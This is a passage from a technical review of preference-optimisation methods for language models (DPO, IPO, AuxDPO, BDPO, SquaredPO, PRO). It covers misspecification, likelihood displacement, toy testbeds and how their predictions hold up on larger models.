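They then tried the same experiment on language. They trained three models on the One Billion Word corpus: one on all sentences under 50 tokens, one on sentences of at most 20 tokens, and one on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. The last two served as simulated annotators that preferred short and long sentences, respectively.

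Before pooling them, the experimenters had to deal with the length bias of the Bradley-Terry rule. The table below shows how often each model, acting as an annotator, prefers the shorter sentence. Short means up to 20 tokens, medium 21 to 29, and long 30 or more. "Per token" is the version of the rule that uses average log-probability.

| Annotator trained on | Short over medium | Short over long | Medium over long |
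|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences, Bradley-Terry | 91% | 99% | 92% |
| All sentences, per token | 40% | 36% | 46% |
| Short sentences, Bradley-Terry | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Short sentences, per token | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Long sentences, Bradley-Terry | 92% | 97% | 79% |
| Long sentences, per token | 25% | 5% | 16% |

Under the ordinary rule, all three annotators strongly prefer short sentences, so pooling the two specialists would have created no conflict to study. They disagree as intended under the per-token rule, so Dumoulin and colleagues used it for both the annotators and the learner.

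Pairs drawn from the general model were labelled in two ways, giving two datasets. In the first, a coin flip decided which specialist judged each pair. In the second, a single annotator judged every pair using the average of the two specialists' distributions, and so liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones. The model trained on the second dataset learned to produce both short and long sentences, while the model trained on the first produced medium-length sentences much more often than either specialist does.

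The table helps explain why. If we average the two specialists' per-token rows, short sentences beat medium ones 60% of the time, medium beat long 57% and short beat long 53%. The specialists' strong, opposing preferences almost cancel out, so their combined labels do little to steer the model away from medium sentences.

The two-component repair did not work here. Dumoulin and colleagues do not diagnose the failure, and the number of possible outcomes, the kind of model and the amount of data relative to the problem all changed between the two experiments. A useful next test would keep the sentences and the two specialists but label each pair with the specialist who judged it. If the model then learned both specialists' preferences, the missing labels would be the obstacle; if it still failed, the cause would be the model or the amount of data.

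## How to test models whose probabilities cannot move independently

In most of the testbeds so far, each outcome had its own logit, so training on A and B did not change C's logit. In a neural network, the same weights produce the probability of every response, and a change that helps one response usually affects others. A loss that works perfectly on a table of free logits can therefore fail on a network. The network may be unable to represent the policy given by the formula, or training may reach a different policy even if the network can represent the right one.

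### Three responses and one parameter

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a very small example of the first problem. Three responses, y1, y2 and y3, have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry rule. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1). It starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely. Raising θ makes y1 more likely and y2 less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. No value of θ makes both y1 and y2 more likely than y3.

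With free logits and β = 1, DPO would reach (0.24, 0.67, 0.09), with an average reward of 1.58, however often each pair appeared in the data. But with one parameter, the result depends heavily on how many times each pair is compared.

| Comparisons of y1–y2, y2–y3 and y1–y3 | Method | θ | Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | (0.47, 0.21, 0.32) | 0.895 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | (0.37, 0.30, 0.33) | 0.969 |
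| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | (0.19, 0.51, 0.30) | 1.199 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | (0.21, 0.48, 0.31) | 1.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | −0.10 | (0.30, 0.37, 0.33) | 1.03 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | (0.19, 0.51, 0.30) | 1.20 |

The untrained policy has an average reward of 1. On the unbalanced data, DPO and IPO both lower the average reward and make the best response the least likely. Minimizing the DPO loss with exact preference probabilities gives the same θ of 0.40, so sampling noise is not the cause.

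The comparisons of y1 with y3 cause the problem. The annotator prefers y1 in 73% of them, and the policy can match this only by raising θ, which also lowers the probability of y2. The ten other comparisons, five for each remaining pair, favor lowering θ but are too few to outweigh them. With those ten held fixed, the slope of the loss at θ = 0 changes sign at about 18 comparisons of y1 with y3, so DPO improves the policy when there are fewer and damages it when there are more.

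Changing β does not fix this. The loss depends on θ only through the product βθ, so DPO ends at θ = 0.40/β. A larger β makes the mistake smaller but does not change the sign of θ.

IPO does less damage than DPO in the table because it was more strongly regularised than DPO, which also made it do less good on the balanced data. A hand calculation reproduces both IPO results with τ = 1, which corresponds to DPO with β = 4 near the reference policy. At that β, DPO would end at 0.10 on the unbalanced data and −0.11 on the balanced data, almost exactly where IPO does.

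### The geometry

A reward function for three responses is a point in three dimensions. Adding a constant to all three rewards changes nothing, so only two dimensions matter. The implicit rewards of this policy, β log(π/π_ref), cover only a line in that plane, the multiples of (1, −1, 0). The true reward lies off this line, so the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth.

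DPO selects the point on the line whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the annotator's. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it measures closeness by the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears. Because the true reward is off the line, changing the weights changes which point DPO selects. If the true reward were on the line, the weights would not matter, because one point would fit every pair.

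RLHF has to choose from the same line, but it weights the responses by the reference policy and ignores the pair counts (assuming that its reward model is accurate). Near the reference policy, its best θ is

θ ≈ Cov(r, v) / (β Var(v)), with v = (1, −1, 0),

where the covariance and variance are taken under the reference policy. Here the covariance is −1/3 and the variance 2/3, so θ is −0.5/β for either dataset. RLHF also cannot lower the average reward. The starting policy pays no divergence penalty, so any policy that beats it on the full objective must earn at least as much reward.

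The two methods nearly agree when the pairs come from the reference policy. A uniform policy would produce roughly equal counts, and with equal counts DPO ends at −0.43, close to −0.5. The remaining difference approaches zero as the annotator's preferences weaken. The large failure therefore requires both a restricted model and pairs whose frequencies do not match the reference policy. It can occur even when every response is well covered. Such mismatches are common because developers often train on other models' responses.

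This difference between DPO and RLHF remains even with exact preference probabilities, unlike the one Yang and colleagues derive by scoring each pair only by its recorded winner.

Even a language model with billions of parameters can be restricted in this sense, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to known cases. Suppose a simple program accepts or rejects the outputs of an ordinary autoregressive model (one that writes token by token). For some such programs, no autoregressive model can reproduce the distribution of the accepted outputs, and the best available policy may look little like that target.

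### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data during training. The offsets absorb whatever the policy cannot express. They must not change where RLHF would move the policy if they were added to the true reward.

In the example, this condition means that y1 and y2 must have the same offset. Call it c, and set the offset of y3 to zero. The model's three reward gaps then have to satisfy

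2βθ = −1, βθ + c = 1 and −βθ + c = 2.

The solution is βθ = −0.5 and c = 1.5. All three gaps now fit exactly, so the counts no longer affect the solution, and θ is the same in both halves of the table.

AuxDPO only approximates the optimum. Its theory holds for large β, when the policy stays close to its starting point. At β = 10, it gives θ = −0.050, and the exact RLHF optimum for this policy is −0.053. At β = 1, which fits the DPO results in the table, the exact optimum is about −1.0, with an average reward of 1.42, and AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only half as far.

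The condition is hard to impose on a language model because it involves the gradient of the reference model's log-probability for every response in the data. If the model has more parameters than there are responses and these gradients are linearly independent, only all-zero offsets meet the condition exactly. The large-model version therefore penalises violations within each batch and includes a second term to keep the offsets from going to zero. It also needs more memory. On most of the processors used for an 8-billion-parameter model, reserved memory rose from 26 to 81 gibibytes.

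AuxDPO nevertheless outperformed DPO. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

They also varied the model's capacity by unfreezing only some of its layers, with 20 seeds for each setting. AuxDPO did much better than DPO when very few parameters could change, as the theory predicts. But its 12-point advantage with every parameter trainable is larger than one would expect if it helped only by compensating for limited capacity. The offsets may also help in other ways, such as by reducing the influence of pairs that are hard to fit. Training with random offsets of the same size would be a useful control.

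### Why both probabilities can fall

Likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of preferred responses during training, is the best-known effect of shared parameters. The DPO loss allows it because the loss constrains only the relative probability of the two responses, not the probability of each. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this weakness likelihood underdetermination.

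Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, and let β be 1. The loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the preferred response's probability to 0.8 and leaves the rejected one at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.41. If training instead halves the preferred response's probability to 0.2 and cuts the rejected one's to 0.01, the loss falls further, to 0.18. In the second case, the total probability of the other responses, which nobody has judged, rises from 0.5 to 0.79.

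Training won't necessarily find such a policy, even though it scores well. With one logit per response, a gradient step on a single pair moves only that pair's logits, by equal and opposite amounts, so the preferred response's probability has to rise. A table of free logits therefore can't show displacement on one pair, even though its loss is just as underdetermined as a network's.

### Two small networks

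Two groups looked for displacement in networks small enough to inspect completely. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) used four prompts and ten responses, of which four were preferred, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the data. The policy was a three-layer network, first trained to give each of the eight responses in the data a probability of 0.12.

During 500 epochs of DPO, the preferred responses first became more likely and then less likely. The probability of the rejected responses fell steeply throughout. Late in training, probability moved to the two responses that were absent from the data.

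Yan and colleagues lowered the initial probability of the preferred responses, the rejected ones or both to 0.02, to imitate data written by another model. The effect was mildest when both started at 0.12. The best response then peaked at about 0.6, and little probability moved to the unseen responses.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared four losses on four prompts with four responses each, using a randomly initialised two-layer network with 32 hidden units.

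| Loss | Change to DPO | Result in the small network |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Preferred and rejected responses both fall; some responses outside the data gain |
| DPOP | Penalty when the preferred response falls below its reference probability | Preferred response barely rises; some responses outside the data gain |
| DPO+NLL | Extra term that raises the preferred response's log-probability | Preferred response rises; the others fall |
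| BDPO | Limit on the influence of the rejected response | Preferred response rises; the others fall |

DPO thus moved probability to responses outside the data in both studies, and DPOP did so in the one study that included it. The comparison used only one run per loss. The description of the data is also inconsistent. According to the main text, each prompt had one pair and two unused responses, but according to an appendix, each had two preferred and two rejected responses, which would leave none outside the data. A replication should first establish which description is correct.

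Both papers explain the result with the same calculation. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability, divided by the slope with respect to the preferred one's, is

−π(y_w) / π(y_l).

As the rejected response becomes rare, this ratio grows very large, so the loss seems only to push that response down further. This growth can't explain displacement on its own, because networks do not adjust probabilities directly. A small change in a weight moves a rare response's probability by a correspondingly small amount, which cancels the growth in the ratio. The loss's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, with size βσ(−βh). Yan and colleagues complete the explanation by adding that the two responses often share tokens and patterns, so pushing one down also lowers the other.

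### Separating the explanations

Researchers have proposed at least four causes of displacement: the two responses are too similar, the network shares internal representations between responses, the network has too little capacity, or the loss does not determine the levels. Won and colleagues' entropy account, covered earlier, is a fifth. These causes usually occur together in a language model, so a toy example that separates them is valuable.

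*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from earlier work by Razin and colleagues, in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". A toy version has only these three responses, each starting at a probability of one third. Each response has a fixed number that stands for its meaning: −1 for No, −2 for Never and 1 for Yes. The test uses three models. The first has a free logit for each response. The second has a single shared weight, and each logit is that weight times the response's number. In the third, each logit is the sum of a free logit and the shared weight times the response's number.

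Training on the single pair, with No always preferred, moves each model's parameters in a constant direction, so the path is easy to calculate. The table shows the three policies when the gap between No and Never reaches 3.

| Model | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free logits | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Shared weight | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.997 |
| Both | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.72 |

The DPO loss is identical in all three rows. It permits displacement in every model, but displacement happens only in the two with a shared weight, so an undetermined loss is not enough to cause it. The gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are also the same in every row, so *Suan* (2026) is incomplete in calling displacement a structural artefact of the gradients of these losses.

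The failure does not require limited capacity either. The third model can represent any distribution over the three responses, yet the probability of No falls below one third and keeps falling as training continues. Cho and colleagues' experiment with small networks suggests the same. BDPO raised the probabilities of the preferred responses in the same kind of network in which DPO failed, so the network could represent a better answer.

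Limited capacity can still be enough to cause a poor result. In the second model, no value of the shared weight gives No a probability above 0.35, so training will give a poor result with any loss. The example with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 is another such case, because its best response loses probability at the exact minimum of the loss, regardless of the optimiser.

No's probability falls because Never's number lies further out in the same direction, so moving away from Never means moving towards Yes. Similarity alone would not cause this. If Never had the same number as No, the shared weight would have no gradient, and No would rise in the third model. An experimenter can vary Never's number to see when displacement begins. Neither of the small-network studies varied how much the responses share, so they show that displacement occurs without isolating its cause. Repeating them with a table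 of logits would be an easy control, because the table has to raise each prompt's preferred response at every step, provided that response is never the rejected one for that prompt.

This example also shows the rise and fall that Yan and colleagues observed. If the second model starts with No at 0.2, Never at 0.7 and Yes at 0.1, No first rises to 0.22 as Never falls sharply, then drops towards zero as Yes approaches 1.

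### Remedies that change the balance of the pushes

The most direct remedy is to add a term that raises the probability of the preferred response. In DPO+NLL, this term is the negative log-likelihood used in ordinary fine-tuning, multiplied by a weight α. A good α is hard to choose. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added term pushes the preferred response's probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO, so training resembles ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. In plots of the loss, Cho and colleagues found that α of 0.1 or less left DPO's behaviour almost unchanged, while α of 10 moved the policy far from the reference.

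BDPO, their own method, weakens the push on the rejected response instead. In the loss, it replaces π(y_l) with a mixture,

λ π(y_l) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y_l),

which can't fall to zero. At λ = 0.5, the push on the rejected response's log-probability is half as strong as on the preferred one's at the start of training, and one eleventh as strong once the rejected response has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability. If every step lowers the loss on a prompt with a single pair, the preferred response can never drop below half its reference probability. That still leaves room for considerable displacement. And the optimum for such a pair gives the preferred response a probability of 1 at every β, so BDPO does not solve the problem of one-sided comparisons.

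Flex-DPO, from Yan and colleagues, uses separate values of β for the preferred and rejected responses and lowers the one for the rejected response. They report promising results on their small network. On a poem-writing task with a language model, they held the preferred response's β at 0.1 and found no consistent improvement from lowering the rejected response's β below about 0.08.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence from which DPO's loss is derived with one built from a function f of the ratio t = π/π_ref. This turns DPO's log t into f′(t). According to their theory, f must have its minimum at t = 1 or above to resist displacement. The usual function for the KL divergence, t log t, has its minimum at about 0.37. They choose f(t) = (log t)²/2 and call the resulting loss SquaredPO. It acts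 like DPO with a β that grows as a response's probability falls relative to the reference. When the preferred response falls to half its reference probability, its β doubles.

The condition on f is less informative than it looks because it depends on how f is written. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f moves its minimum but changes neither the divergence nor the loss. For example, t log t − t + 1 gives the same KL divergence and DPO loss as t log t, but its minimum is at 1, so DPO passes the test when f is written this way. Pipano and colleagues describe their condition as necessary but not sufficient, but since the same loss can pass or fail it, the changing β better explains what SquaredPO does.

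When Llama 3 8B was trained with DPO for four epochs on a summarisation dataset, 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch kept falling in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, only 4.21% did. Preferred responses still lost probability on average with SquaredPO, but much less than with DPO. Tests on a small testbed should also check for a side effect. The function (log t)/t, where t is the preferred response's probability divided by its probability under the reference policy, peaks when t is about 2.7. Once t passes that value, the loss starts to push the response's probability back down.

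### Remedies that fix the levels

Guo and colleagues address the underdetermined loss itself. They show that the population DPO loss splits into two parts. The first raises or lowers the log-probability of each response according to how far its win rate is above or below one half. The second is a regulariser that pulls the gaps between responses towards zero. It does not use the labels, so there is no reason to compute it only on the labelled pairs, as ordinary DPO in effect does.

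PRO computes the regularizer over all possible responses. To make this tractable, it groups all the responses outside the data into one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the others. For pairwise data, one version of PRO amounts to DPO with artificial comparisons added, in which each labelled response is compared with the hyper response and preferred half the time.

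If an optimum exists, it fixes the total probability of the responses outside the data, but not how that probability is divided among them. A labelled response's ratio of new to reference probability ends up higher than the ratio for that whole group if its win rate is above average, and lower if its win rate is below average. With a single pair, the preferred response has the highest ratio. Because the ratios average to 1 under the reference policy, the preferred response must gain probability.

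Guo and colleagues tested PRO only on language models, where it raised the probability of preferred responses, but its effect can also be predicted for the example with No, Never and Yes. If β is 1 and the regulariser gives equal weight to the labelled responses and the hyper response, the free logits and the third model should both end with No at 0.52, Never at 0.18 and Yes at 0.30. The shared weight no longer matters, as long as the model has enough capacity. The second model, which lacks that capacity, should end with No at 0.32, slightly below where it started. PRO would therefore remove the displacement caused by the path of training and leave only the part caused by limited capacity.

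*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a closely related diagnosis, attributing displacement to an implicit reward that lacks normalisation and so cannot account for unseen responses. The paper finds displacement concentrated on low-probability tokens, and its regulariser makes most of its corrections there. A testbed with one token per response can't check that part of the claim.

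### Remedies that change the data

If particular pairs cause the problem, one can remove them. Razin and colleagues scored pairs by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are. Chen, Chen and colleagues report that filtering out the worst pairs could work better than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss. Filtering also discards whatever the model could learn from those pairs, and two other methods are designed to keep them.

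ComPO, proposed by Chen, Chen and colleagues, makes small random changes to the policy and checks whether each one raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. It combines these yes-or-no results into a direction for the update. A change that lowers both probabilities does not count as an improvement, even if it widens the gap between them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs in a curriculum, which presents training data in a planned order. Its method, MixDPO, outperformed both DPOP and DPO+NLL with Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback.

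The example with No, Never and Yes would be a hard test for ComPO. In the second model, starting from equal probabilities, any small change to the shared weight moves No and Never in the same direction, so none would pass the check and the policy should stay where it is. In the third model, some changes raise No and lower Never, so ComPO should find them and avoid the path that DPO takes.

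## How to check a toy result on language models

The first step in checking a toy finding is to restate it as a prediction that an experiment on language models could contradict. "IPO regularises better than DPO" is too vague. A testable version is that cutting the regularisation strength tenfold lowers accuracy on new prompts more for DPO than for IPO when every pair has only one label. It also helps to name a case in which the effect should disappear, because if it still appears there, it may have some other cause.

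The next step is to test the prediction on a small language task where a program can calculate the true reward, such as the length of a response or whether a sum is correct. If the prediction holds, the experimenter can keep the same task but make the learner infer the reward from comparisons, and then move to a full-size model with real preferences.

Taking these steps one at a time makes failures easier to explain. For example, when Dumoulin and colleagues moved from coffee temperatures to sentences, their method for separating annotators stopped working, and too much had changed at once to tell why.

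### Fresh samples and rejected responses

Tajwar and colleagues tested two ideas using nearly all of these steps. The first is on-policy sampling, which means training on responses that the current policy has just written. The second is a negative gradient, their term for any part of a loss that lowers the probability of particular responses. DPO and IPO have one because they push down the rejected response's probability.

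Imitation methods have no negative gradient. Pref-FT is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Best-of-N samples several responses and imitates the one with the highest reward. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) imitates all the sampled responses but weights the better ones more. Fresh samples and negative gradients were both predicted to help most when the best responses are rare under the reference policy.

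The ten-token bandit described earlier supported the first half of this, since old samples did more harm when good responses were rare. It also supported the second half, since IPO trained on fixed data found better policies than best-of-N and RWR, and its lead over the best imitation method shrank when the reference policy already favoured good responses. Adding a term to best-of-N that pushes down bad responses closed most of its gap to IPO. The rest of the method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the negative gradient caused IPO's lead.

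The result also depended on the size of the toy problem, though. On a bandit with one-token responses, best-of-N beat IPO when good responses were common. Someone who tested only that bandit might have drawn the opposite conclusion about negative gradients.

A short calculation shows why imitation can fall behind. Suppose both responses in a pair come from the reference policy, and let w(y) be the win rate of y against that policy, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The probability that y is the preferred response in a pair is then

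2 π_ref(y) w(y),

and Pref-FT converges to this distribution. A win rate cannot exceed one, so Pref-FT can at most double the probability of any response. In the three-outcome testbed it would end at (0.29, 0.36, 0.35), while DPO at β = 1 ends at (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) and moves further if β is lower. If the best response has a probability of one in a million, doubling it achieves very little.

Tajwar and colleagues explain the difference by the direction of the KL divergence. They prove that imitation on fixed data minimises the divergence from the best policy to the trained one. This penalises the trained policy for missing any good response, so it spreads probability widely. On-policy methods minimise the divergence in the other direction, which lets the policy settle quickly on a few good responses. For negative gradients, they prove a weaker result, that some dataset always exists on which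 pushing down the rejected responses widens the gap at least as much as imitation does. This may not hold for a particular dataset.

### The same predictions on language models

The language tasks used rewards based on length, which a reward model had to learn from preference pairs. In Min Length, the best response is as short as possible, and the reference policy rarely writes such responses. In Mode Length, the best response has the average length in the data, 203. Skew Length also rewards short responses, but its preference data differ from what the reference policy writes because 95% of the responses are cut to a random, usually short, length.

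The experimenters varied how fresh the responses were by changing how many the policy generated before each round of training. Every gradient step used 64 responses. With rounds of 64, every step used responses from the current policy. With rounds of 256, the last of the four steps used responses that were three updates old.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, shortened its responses faster with small rounds than with large ones in both Min Length and Skew Length, and the differences in learned reward were larger in Skew Length. Round size made little difference in Mode Length. RWR and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, followed the same pattern, apart from some unstable runs. DPO clearly beat Pref-FT on the two tasks that reward short responses and matched it on Mode Length. These results are the most convincing part of the study because both effects faded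 on Mode Length, as predicted.

The full-scale test of fresh samples used Pythia-1.4B as the reference policy and prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences. A separate "gold" reward model chose between two responses to each prompt. Larger rounds again led to lower gold rewards for RWR and REINFORCE. The test of negative gradients also included Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, which has about ten times as much data. DPO raised the gold reward more than Pref-FT did on both datasets.

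| Prediction | Bandit | Length tasks | Full-scale runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples help | Yes | Yes, except in Mode Length | Yes, on AlpacaFarm |
| They help most when the best responses are rare | Yes | Yes | No comparison |
| Pushing down rejected responses beats imitation | Yes, with ten tokens | Yes, except in Mode Length | Yes, on both datasets |
| Combining the two is better still | Yes | Yes, except in Mode Length | No comparison in the main experiments |

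The second row has a gap because the full-scale runs had no counterpart to Mode Length. Tajwar and colleagues argue that the best responses are rare in practice because annotators prefer long ones. That is plausible, but a test would need a dataset in which the best responses are common. A reward model scored the full-scale runs, so they also don't show whether people would prefer the results.

The last row of the table refers to on-policy DPO or IPO, in which the policy samples several responses, a reward model ranks them, and the policy is trained on the resulting pairs. This method beat both offline training and on-policy imitation on the bandit. On-policy DPO also beat PPO on the two tasks that reward short responses.

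The bandit was a poorer guide to how many times one can reuse a sample. With RWR, five gradient steps on each batch worked better than two, and ten better than seven, which suggests no clear rule. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight steps per batch as with one, while best-of-N improved with two steps and got worse with many. Unlike best-of-N, PPO limits the influence of samples that no longer resemble the current policy.

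Likelihood displacement also varied. On the bandit, IPO raised the probability of preferred responses when there were few prompts and lowered it when there were many. DPO lowered that probability for Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm but raised it for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. Tajwar and colleagues point to the larger model and to pairs whose responses differ more, such as one from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. But both the model and the data changed between these runs, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

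### Arithmetic puzzles with an exact score

A task with right and wrong answers removes the need for a reward model. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to combine N numbers to reach a target K. Given 2, 3, 4 and 6 and a target of 24, for example, it could add 4 and 6, subtract 2 and multiply by 3. A program gives a reward of 1 for a correct solution, 0.1 for a well-formed attempt that misses the target, and 0 otherwise.

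The model used the GPT-2 architecture and had 124 million parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, it solved 43.5% of new puzzles of familiar kinds and 8.8% of puzzles from two combinations of N and K that were missing from its training data. The researchers then built 86,000 preference pairs, each with a correct solution as the preferred response and one of the model's failed attempts as the rejected one.

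These labels are entirely one-sided, so the bandit results predict that DPO will need a larger β while IPO will work with a small one. On familiar puzzles, DPO was stable only at larger values of β and IPO's accuracy changed little across the range, as predicted. However, IPO at a given β is about as strongly regularised as DPO at four times that β, so using the same range for both gave IPO an advantage. A fairer sweep would extend IPO's range to values four times smaller.

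DPO did no better than the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar puzzles, even at its best β. According to the paper's text, IPO did improve performance on these puzzles, but according to a figure caption, neither method improved generalisation. So the puzzle results support the toy finding about sensitivity to β, but don't settle whether IPO generalises better.

### What sweeps on larger models show

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three seven-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1, then used short tests to measure how strongly each model favoured correct answers over incorrect ones. Mistral's average logic score was positive at β values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, but negative at every other value tested, including 0.009. LLaMA-2's logic scores stayed negative, and Qwen's scores changed gradually.

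The sharp transitions in Mistral are weak evidence. The experiment used only three logic questions, and each run had 200 steps of four pairs. The highest logic score was 0.16, and the standard deviation across five runs at β = 0.006 was about 0.13, so chance could easily change the sign of a score. Pollanen acknowledges that results near the transition depend on the seed.

The sweep also compared capability with the preference margin, which measures how well the policy separates the two responses in a pair. On LLaMA-2, the margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 settings, and the model with the largest margin was one of the worst at logic. On Mistral, the correlation was +0.27. Both quantities vary with β, so the negative correlation doesn't prove that a larger margin damages logic, but it does show that the margin is an unsafe way to choose a model.

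Pollanen describes a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, the reverse of the usual reading. Which reading is right depends on how the margin is defined. Mistral's margin rose from 1.4 at β = 0.0005 to 8.3 at β = 0.1. If the margin is βh, the gap h fell from 2,800 to 83, and the larger β kept the policy closer to its reference. If the margin is h alone, the larger β moved the policy further from its reference, which can happen in very short runs. Recording h and βh separately avoids this ambiguity.

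Another result suggests that training at a high β does lasting damage. Over five seeds, Mistral's logic score averaged 0.29 after training at β = 0.01 alone, but −0.12 when it was first trained at β = 0.02. The second procedure took twice as many steps, though, so longer training could explain the drop equally well. Training for all 400 steps at β = 0.01 would test this.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) provides better evidence that training for too long does harm. Yamamoto and Kawahara first taught Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles. They then built preference pairs with a correct answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Before preference training, the model correctly answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions about the articles.

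At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, accuracy fell sharply late in training with every loss tested, including IPO. The following table gives the best and final accuracy for DPO and for SD-DPO, the paper's own method.

| Learning rate | DPO, best | DPO, final | SD-DPO, best | SD-DPO, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 52.8% | 47.0% | 56.6% | 50.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.0% | 54.6% | 59.2% | 58.0% |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.5% | 56.3% | 58.0% | 57.2% |

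Lowering the learning rate almost eliminated DPO's decline. At the middle rate, IPO reached 55.7%, slightly below both DPO and the starting model, so its finite target didn't visibly help. The amount of training mattered more than the shape of the loss.

The labels also mattered, because about two thirds of the rejected responses were factually correct and differed from the preferred ones only in style, so DPO was making correct answers less likely. SD-DPO uses a judge model to find these pairs, reverses their labels, and gives each pair half the weight of the others so that the effects of style cancel out. Its best results averaged 58.6% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. No setting of ordinary DPO did clearly better than the starting model.

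A third set of measurements also suggests that training was unfinished. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures how often preference-trained models give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most did so on fewer than 60% of pairs. Zephyr 7B, a DPO-trained model, did so on 42% of AlpacaFarm pairs, or 54% with log-probabilities averaged per token.

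Even the policy that best optimizes DPO's objective can rank some pairs wrongly, so the researchers calculated that policy's accuracy from the share of raters who chose each response. For Zephyr, the median accuracy over a range of β values was 99%, or 98% when measured per token, so the objective accounts for only a small part of the failure.

Correcting a ranking can require a very low loss. If the reference policy gives the rejected response a log-probability 50 higher than the preferred response and β is 0.1, the loss on that pair has to fall from 0.69 to 0.007 before the ranking changes. In a DPO run on Pythia 2.8B, fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings had been corrected when the validation loss reached its minimum.

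Training longer would correct more rankings but might make the model worse. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. A toy experiment that judges a loss only by how many pairs the trained model ranks correctly could therefore favour settings that produce worse text.

### Does IPO's advantage survive equal tuning?

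Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the fairest comparison of objectives, with careful tuning. On summarisation, the best DPO, IPO and SimPO models won 91.2%, 91.4% and 91.6% of comparisons, respectively. On six mathematics benchmarks, their average accuracies were 30.2%, 30.0% and 28.9% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 32.8%, 32.3% and 31.5% with a 14-billion-parameter one. IPO had the best length-controlled win rate with Mistral 7B, but it did not consistently beat DPO.

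In the bandit problems, DPO at a given β behaves approximately like IPO at τ = β/4. This approximation predicts the best τ for IPO from the best β for DPO.

| Model and data | Best β for DPO | Predicted τ (β/4) | Best τ for IPO | IPO's target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.005 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 0.00075 | 0.001 | 500 |
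| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.005 | 100 |

The prediction is within a factor of 2.5 in all six cases, which is about as close as such a coarse search allows. The last column is more surprising. On bandits, IPO's advantage comes from its finite target, 1/(2τ). A target of 500 is so far away that a policy may never get near it in one pass through the data, and until it does, the IPO loss is almost a straight line. The DPO loss at β = 0.003 is also nearly straight, since its slope doesn't halve until the gap reaches about 366. Tuning has probably moved both losses into a range where they behave almost the same way.

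Comparing objectives at the same settings can give very different results from comparing them after equal tuning. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems with one learning rate and a β of 0.1. IPO beat DPO by 0.5 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters and by 3.2 points at 1.5 billion, but trailed it by 2.5 points at 7 billion. SimPO ranked last among the preference losses on the smaller models but first on the largest, where it scored 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%.

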